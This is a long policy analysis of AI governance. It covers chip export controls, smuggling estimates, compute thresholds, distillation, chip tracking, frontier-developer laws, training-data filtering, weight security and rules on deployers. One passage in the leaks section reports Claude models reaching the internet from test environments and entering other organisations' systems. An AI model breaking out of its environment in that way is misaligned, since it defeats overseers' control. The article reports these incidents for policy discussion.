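Researchers compare chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 per cent of the world's.

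The researchers reached this estimate in two ways. The first began with the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted or gone missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these came from two cases. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed's data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. The researchers then reduced the total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and raised it for undetected cases. They assumed that investigators find about a quarter of the smuggling, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. This method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

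The second method started from the black market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. The team multiplied the estimated number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, then added an allowance for buyers who do not use dealers. This gave about 700,000 chips.

The similar results offer limited reassurance because both methods depend heavily on guesses about undetected smuggling. If investigators catch 80 per cent of the smuggling, the true total is far lower than if they catch 10 per cent. Two earlier estimates were lower. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated 103,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 alone, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 through 2025. These estimates aren't independent checks, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS one and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

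Other evidence at least confirms that the trade is large. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with sellers' claims implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. Customs records are harder to dismiss. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

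Licensing decisions can matter more than smuggling. An H200 does as many operations per second as an H100, so the chips approved by May 2026 would have added at least 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch AI's middle estimate for two years of smuggling.

### How large the gap is

China accounts for about 10 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, compared with 72 per cent for the United States. China's share includes the chips it makes itself but excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

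Chinese factories can't close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

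The Institute for Progress calculated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips produced in 2026, depending on how one scores Blackwell chips. The institute used this calculation to argue against selling H200-class chips to China. The calculation assumes a ban that nobody has managed to enforce, so it is best read as an upper limit on what the controls could achieve.

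Chinese chips also take more work to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), practitioners at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 put Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the leading chips.

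### Counting the operations in a training run

A government can also limit training directly, by applying a rule to any model trained with more than a set number of operations, called a *compute threshold*. Some laws use one to set which developers have safety duties, and the diffusion rule used 10²⁶ operations to set which closed models' weights needed an export licence.

Developers can estimate the total before they begin. When a model processes a token, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again. Training therefore needs about six operations per weight per token:

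C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of active weights and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion active weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, so it would need slightly more computing power for the same amount of text. For a model built from experts, the formula counts only the weights used for each token. Counting all 2.8 trillion of K3's weights would make the result 27 times larger.

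An H100 can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, or roughly 40 per cent of its maximum at 16-bit precision. At that speed, 20,000 H100s, equal to 3 per cent of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate, would train the example model in about 17 days. A developer needs many more operations for experiments and failed runs, and the largest models need more than this example. Even so, controls that let through several hundred thousand chips can't be expected to stop any particular model of this size.

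### Why a threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency triples every year, work that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3).

Tripling is close to the best-known measurement. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14). The last row of the table assumes progress is now twice as fast as their central estimate.

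| Time for the required computation to halve | Gain in efficiency per year | Time for 10²⁶ operations to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.4 years |
| 4 months | 8 times | 1.1 years |

At the central rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025, when the Biden administration published its diffusion rule, would need about 1.4 × 10²⁵ by December 2026, only slightly more than in the example above. The estimate uses models from 2012 to 2023, before developers began spending heavily on teaching models to reason, so the current rate could be quite different.

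A fixed threshold can also become too broad. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so more companies can afford to train models above the threshold. A threshold meant for a few frontier developers can therefore end up covering many ordinary ones, while models as capable as those that first caused concern fall below it. Raising the threshold would exempt more ordinary developers, but it would also exempt more of those capable models. A regulator concerned about a particular danger would do better to use the threshold only to decide which models to test.

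### Learning from someone else's model

Distillation, which trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer benefit from computation that another company paid for. The formula counts the operations used to train the new model but omits those that went into the stronger one.

In January 2025, DeepSeek measured how much a small model gains from training on a larger model's answers. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on answers from its much larger R1, and the result scored 72.6 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it scored 47 per cent.

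In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. Even at 5,000 tokens each, Moonshot's exchanges would total about 17 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 20 trillion in the example. Distillation on that scale could teach a model how to reason or use tools, but the developer would still need the chips to train it on everything else.

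A developer who relies on distillation also needs a better model to copy, so distillation can help Chinese companies stay close behind American ones but is unlikely to put them ahead. Companies that host models can close suspicious accounts, but they can't do much about people who collect answers slowly through many ordinary-looking ones. Closing accounts also doesn't protect open-weight models, which people can distil without an account.

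### Spreading the training over many sites

Chips training a model normally exchange updates constantly, so developers put them close together. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then the sites combine their changes and continue training from the result. In its main experiment, with eight groups of machines, DiLoCo matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

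In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. Training it on a trillion tokens took 6 × 10²² operations, one two-hundredth of the number in the example. Large companies can do far more with their own sites and fast private cables. Google, for example, has trained Gemini models across several data centres.

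Spreading a training run across several data centers makes it harder to find but does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so this is a bigger problem for inspectors looking for one enormous building than for export controls. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule is meant to account for this by adding together the chips in "linked data centers" that operate as a single system.

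### Thinking for longer

A limit on training computation would not count the computation a model uses after training. A finished model can often do better on a hard problem if it works for longer or makes several attempts. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI reasoning test in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computation.

The extra work takes much more computing power than answering a single question but far less than a training run. A model needs about two operations per active weight to process a token. For a model with 100 billion active weights, processing the 100 million tokens that AISI allows for a simulated cyberattack would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one six-hundred-thousandth of the training example. An attacker could make many such attempts on a modest number of rented chips.

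Chip controls also restrict inference, but they restrict a company with millions of customers much more than they restrict a small group with one dangerous goal.

### Renting chips abroad

The largest gap in the controls has probably been cloud computing. A Chinese company could generally rent advanced chips in Malaysia from a Malaysian company without an American licence, although it needed one to own the same chips there. The licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May.

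Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on Blackwell-class chips that they use through offshore partners. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. That figure covers the whole rental market rather than China's share, but 2 per cent of it would be 180,000 H100-equivalents, nine times as many as the 17-day run above requires.

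Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let the government control such rentals directly. The November rule controls them indirectly through chip sales, by requiring an exporter to get a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies.

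The rule defines "significant" as a combined performance score above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, they would take about 15 months to finish the example training run. A developer could rent just under the limit from many unconnected companies, but would then have to coordinate the sites over ordinary internet connections.

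Data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips. That threat should worry a company that plans to keep buying from Nvidia much more than one that has all the chips it wants. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned operations.

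A Chinese customer could still hide behind a company registered elsewhere. Johnson reports that exporters and data centres must look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. ChinaTalk argues that the government needs this kind of check to enforce even its existing rules. Banks have had to do similar checks for decades, but these have not stopped criminals from opening accounts.

### Two ways to read Kimi K3

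Some people see K3 as proof that the controls have failed. A Chinese company released it after almost four years of restrictions, and it was only 95 days behind the best American models on one general index. Critics quoted by Graylin and colleagues argue that the controls were supposed to prevent offshore training and more efficient methods. They add that developers keep these skills permanently, while a later president can undo the controls.

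Others think Moonshot lacked chips, since it had to suspend new subscriptions within days and rely on outside hosts. Chinese developers also spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips, while American developers can use that time to improve theirs. Supporters of the controls told Graylin and colleagues that the controls are meant to cause this extra work and the two-generation gap in chips.

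The two sides are partly measuring different things. Training one strong model takes a large but temporary supply of chips, which smuggling or rental can provide. Serving millions of people, or running hundreds of experiments to find the next improvement, takes a large supply all the time. K3 is good evidence that the controls did not prevent the training of a strong model. Moonshot's trouble with subscriptions suggests that they limit the constant supply, though a sudden rush of customers can overwhelm an American company too.

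If Moonshot trained K3 on restricted American chips, as Michael Kratsios of the White House has said, then enforcement was weak, and better enforcement might have delayed the model. Even perfect enforcement would not have stopped K3 if Moonshot used only Chinese chips, but that seems less likely because Chinese developers rely widely on foreign chips for frontier training. Nobody knows how strong K3 would have been without any controls, and some of its closeness to American models may come from distillation.

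Graylin and colleagues conclude that the controls impose measurable costs but that tightening them further will achieve less, because Chinese companies have learned to adapt. That seems fair for training. However, their report predates the November rule, and offshore rental was the most important adaptation.

The controls may perversely encourage open weights, because a developer without enough chips to serve its own customers has a stronger reason to publish its model and let other companies run it. Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that their reasons for openness were commercial, which is consistent with this. If chip shortages do encourage publication, the controls limit Chinese developers' capacity to run their models but make those models much harder to withdraw. Several developers also claimed that a shortage of chips leaves them fewer resources for safety testing. They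 have an interest in saying so because they want the controls lifted, but a company short of chips probably would cut testing before training.

### Chips that report where they are

Export officials usually don't know where a chip goes after its first sale. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way of revealing whether they have been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the options as inspections of data centres, statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves.

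The signal method relies on the speed of light:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply in less than 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. A slow reply gives inspectors a reason to visit, though it doesn't prove that the chip has moved, since networks are often slow.

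The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because a machine in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. Officials would then have to treat long periods offline as suspicious, even though chips in secure data centres may be offline for legitimate reasons.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for the claim. But his account is plausible, because Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that data-centre customers could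 use to check where their chips were.

The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March lists "periodic" inspections as one option, which would satisfy the law even if the chips sent no signals. An owner who knows when inspectors will arrive can borrow chips for the day. The same version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The bill was part of the negotiations over the defence bill, and as of early December 2026 no American law required chips to report their location.

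A location check doesn't show what a chip is doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep a full log of the run. Inspectors could later choose a few fingerprints, repeat that part of the training and see whether the results matched. Nvidia's H100 can already prove to a remote user that it is a genuine chip running approved software, which would be one part of such a system. The other parts are still being researched, and no government requires the system.

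Any such feature gives foreign buyers a reason to choose other suppliers. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking or remote shutdown features, and Nvidia denied that it did. Chinese companies have few good alternatives for now, but buyers in other countries might also dislike owning machines that send information to the US government.

Millions of chips without trackers are already in use, and nobody will recall them. This matters less than it would for files, because old chips quickly become less important. If sales abroad kept growing 2.5-fold each year, two years after a tracking requirement began, untracked chips would account for only about 16 per cent of the AI computing power ever sold abroad.

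## Can large developers be bound before they release a model?

When a large developer finishes training a model, the weights are stored on machines that it owns or rents. Until the developer shares them, one known organisation controls every copy, and an order to that organisation can delay the release, require tests or keep the weights private.

Hosting a model extends this period, which is why the US government could still withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release. A developer that publishes weights chooses when the period ends. Until then, the developer knows far more than any official about what the model can do, so most laws on developers start by requiring them to disclose how they manage the risks.

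### The rules for large developers

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" duties | In force | Developers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ training operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | $1 million per violation |
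| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Developers above both of California's limits | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six companies that signed it | None |

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. Since August 2025 these companies have had to document new models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation if they publish the weights and describe the model's design and use. They lose that exemption if the model poses a *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

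A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that line or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026. It can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, though this would have little effect on weights already published. A fine may also be hard to collect from a company with no staff or assets in Europe.

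California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and summarise its assessments when it releases a model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble SB 53 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws cover open weights, but neither state can stop a developer from releasing a model it has honestly described as dangerous. For a company just over the revenue threshold for coverage, California's maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

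The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds may matter a good deal for open models. By the formula in the previous section, a model with K3's 104 billion active weights crosses the European threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training and California's after about 160 trillion. The developer of a strong open-weight model could therefore have serious duties under European law but none under California's.

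California nearly enacted a much tougher law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required safety protocols before training began, audited safeguards before release and the ability to shut a model down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, then dropped it in amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated.

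### What the six companies promised

President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord addresses some of the same issues but is not legally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports.

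The accord gave no dates, but the White House published some after officials met the companies in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline and release several models before an auditor had reported on any of them.

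Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Companies still have reasons to comply, because investors and customers would notice a public failure, and the June order showed that the administration can act harshly towards a developer it distrusts. Those pressures work best on companies that want to stay on good terms with the administration. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Amazon, which published the strongest American open-weight model two days before the White House announced the deadlines.

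The accord also suits hosted models better than published ones, because a company can't monitor a model after deployment if it runs on servers the company doesn't control. Any useful audit of an open-weight model therefore has to take place before the weights are published.

### Proposals for compulsory testing

No federal law requires a developer to submit a model for testing before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed shortly before the June shutdown, invited companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order created no power to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. A week later, the administration instead used export law to block a launch.

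Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act, S.5061, would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine a frontier model at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The agency could not veto the release or order changes. Access might still be useful, because officials who found something alarming would have three weeks to persuade the developer or look for another legal power. With K3, officials had eleven days and no right to see the weights.

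A bill from the U.S. Senate (2026), which Warner's office posted in July, would set up an AI risk board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines a frontier model as one that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, or "could be modified" to do so. This definition would not go out of date as a compute threshold does, and it covers capabilities that fine-tuning might add after release. But developers may not know whether a model meets the definition until they have tested the finished model, whereas they can estimate its computation before training.

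Congress has found it hard to agree on anything stronger. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a bill that Senate negotiators were drafting in September. It would have imposed a duty of care on developers, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. On the day of the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass another of his bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting, Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

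By early December there were three more ambitious proposals: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest because it would require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

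The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) relied on government-licensed outside assessors to review the largest developers' safety frameworks and practices. Trahan has since revised the bill, but licensing would fix one weakness of the White House accord, under which each company chooses and hires its own auditor.

Requiring a licence to release a model would be a prior restraint if courts treated weights as speech, so the MONITOR Act would be safer with short deadlines and prompt judicial review. The more immediate problem is that this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill must be reintroduced if it has not passed by then.

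However, the politics have shifted towards regulation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte proposed a draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

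### Licences for the weights themselves

The Biden administration's diffusion rule, published in January 2025 and in place for four months, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries were largely exempt. The rule also covered some weights that foreigners had produced on advanced American chips.

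The export rule did not restrict published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since a foreign government would gain little by obtaining them. A developer therefore needed a licence to send its weights privately to one customer in Brazil, but could publish them to everyone there without one. Officials left published weights unrestricted because the NTIA had studied them in 2024 and advised the government to monitor rather than restrict them, having found too little evidence that their risks outweighed their benefits.

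Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation. Companies therefore never had to comply with the weights control, and we can't tell how well it would have worked. It would probably have made companies more careful about where they stored weights and which foreign partners received copies.

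China is now considering a control that would cover publication. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying a restricted model on machines overseas but not using one through a website, an app or an API. In June the US government had done roughly the reverse by restricting foreigners' access to models whose weights companies had not released.

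Technology already public through open-source releases or papers, such as K3, would be exempt from the Chinese controls. New open-source exports of restricted technology would go through a simplified licensing process, but officials could still refuse a licence. Moonshot has its staff and offices in China, within those officials' jurisdiction. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

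The draft could thus give Beijing the power over Chinese open-weight models that Washington lacked in July. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Open models have won Chinese developers a large foreign following, and if the government values that influence, it may refuse very few export licences. It might also refuse licences to protect a commercial or military advantage, yet approve a model that worried foreign safety researchers.

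### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also change what it releases. Developers add most safeguards after the main phase of training, by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, and people who hold the weights can remove these safeguards. A developer can instead filter a subject out of the training data, which leaves the model with no knowledge of it to recover.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They built a two-stage filter to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from training data. It flagged suspicious documents using a list of technical terms, then used a small language model to select which of those to discard. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. The team trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, each with 6.9 billion weights. Some were trained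 on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, but they were otherwise alike.

The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the dangerous material, while their scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The team then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. By the team's measure, the filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models protected by methods applied after training.

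That is impressive for such a cheap measure, but 300 million tokens is only about one two-thousandth of the models' training data, and a well-funded group could use more. There is also a much simpler way around the filter, because the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, as a search tool might do. A filtered model therefore has less expertise, but it can still be a capable assistant to someone who already has the right documents.

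Later work has addressed one doubt about the study, whether filtering would work on bigger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering tokens did less damage to neighbouring subjects than filtering documents, and it worked better as the models grew. Their largest filtered model, though still far smaller than a frontier model, did about as badly on medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

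Filters also make mistakes, and a model can learn from a dangerous document that slips through. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues addressed this by steering what a small model learned about biology into a chosen set of weights during training, then deleting those weights. This worked better than filtering when documents were mislabelled. Recovering the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model.

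Results from specialised models are less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. In 2025 a separate team found that fine-tuning restored some of the missing ability. The gap was perhaps easier to fill than in a general language model, because Evo 2 had already learned a great deal about how genes work from other genomes.

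Filtering seems best suited to rare, specialised facts. It would be a poor way to prevent the hacking that frightened officials in 2026. A model learns to break into software largely by learning to write and understand it, and no developer will remove programming from its training data. None of the laws described above requires filtering. A regulator could ask for it in biology with little burden on developers, but a rule in one country would not stop a competitor elsewhere from publishing an unfiltered model.

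### Leaks and theft

Tests, audits and licences required before release depend on the developer keeping control of the weights, because they come too late once someone else has posted the weights.

The best-known failure is the early-2023 leak of the LLaMA weights, which Meta had given to approved researchers. The whole set was roughly 220 gigabytes, a seventh the size of K3. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. Two US senators wrote to Meta that June to complain about its weak precautions. In July Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor, under a licence that allowed most companies to use the model commercially.

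A model from Mistral, a French developer, leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model. In both cases the weights got out through outsiders who had been given a copy, so a developer can reduce the risk considerably by giving outsiders access to a running model instead of the file. Government testing that required developers to hand over weights would also create one more place from which to steal them.

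Keeping out professional spies is harder. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in hardware. They defined five levels of security and judged that no company could yet reach the highest, which should withstand the best efforts of the most capable states. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers but did not promise to stop the most sophisticated states.

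One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a large file takes longer to steal. At one megabit a second, copying K3 would take 144 days instead of a few hours. A thief would have to stay unnoticed for months or take the weights another way, such as by carrying off a drive. This protection weakens as developers learn to fit the same abilities into smaller files.

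Recent accidents suggest that isolating models is difficult even when no one is trying to steal them. Mascellino reports that Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems in four cases, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. These incidents involved the models' actions rather than lost weights, but a connection that a developer doesn't know about could also let data out.

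SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights but sets no standard, so developers mostly decide the level of security themselves. Theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the state might not learn of a theft in time to find the thief.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, is more demanding. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to keep out, including insiders. But the code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights people can already download from the security duty. This is sensible, since a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free. But because open models are some months behind closed ones, the duty to guard a particular model's weights may lapse within a year of its release.

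## Can the businesses that deploy AI be bound instead?

A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public, but a business that uses the model still has to answer to regulators at home. If a bank runs Kimi K3, regulators can identify and locate it and revoke its licence, a court can seize its money, and its customers may leave. This stays true if the bank switches to K3.1 Pro, so a rule about what banks may do with AI doesn't need rewriting whenever a new model comes out.

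The authorities may not even need to know which model a business runs. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal rejected this argument without needing to find out how the chatbot worked.

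Rules on deployers can reduce use and punish misuse, but they don't remove the copies of the software and model weights that people already have. They are more effective when the harm depends on a business that authorities can find.

### Laws against "nudify" apps

A nudify app takes a photograph of a clothed person and uses an image model to produce a fake nude. Anyone with a decent graphics card can do the same with an open-weight image model. But most people would rather use a phone app, and the company that supplies it has to find customers and collect payment.

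| Place | Duties on individuals | Duties on companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such an image, or threaten to | Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request |
| California | Victims can sue people who make or share the images | Companies that knowingly help a nudify service, or recklessly aid one, are also liable |
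| England and Wales | Sharing has been a crime since 2024, and making or requesting an image since February 2026 | Online services must reduce the risk of illegal content, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue |
| European Union | Member states must make sharing a crime by June 2027 | The largest platforms must assess and reduce such risks, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

The federal American law has a gap because an app that makes an image and gives it to the user has published nothing and may host no posts. California's law covers more of the businesses involved. Britain's government announced in December 2025 that it would ban the tools themselves, and EU legislators have moved to do the same through the AI Act.

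Enforcement against the operators has had some success. In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the owners of 16 nudify websites that had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025 ten sites had gone offline or stopped serving California, and one operator had settled for $100,000. In November 2025 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, fined another operator £50,000 for failing to check visitors' ages.

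### Grok in January 2026

The incident that caused the most alarm involved a much larger company. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group had not seen users' requests, so it could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented.

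Governments moved quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok around 10 January. Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general on 14 January, and the European Commission on 26 January. X had already limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that it had stopped the account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia had restored access by early February.

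X therefore changed its product within about three weeks, before any of these investigations had led to a fine, but the change was incomplete. When nine Reuters reporters tested Grok in mid-January with photographs of themselves and one another, it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. In a second round later that month, it did so for 29 of 43, even though the reporters often said that the person pictured had not consented. Public pressure seems to have curbed the images everyone could see more than those Grok made in private.

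### Stores, card companies and advertisements

Most nudify operators are small, and many are abroad, so officials have turned to the companies these operators depend on. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that Chiu's office sent the two companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in July 2026. The letters are threats to sue, not court orders. They gave the companies 28 days to respond and accused them of processing payments for nearly a year after warnings, according to *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (InternetUA, 2026). Apple replied that it already prohibited such apps, had removed three of them and was closing their developers' accounts.

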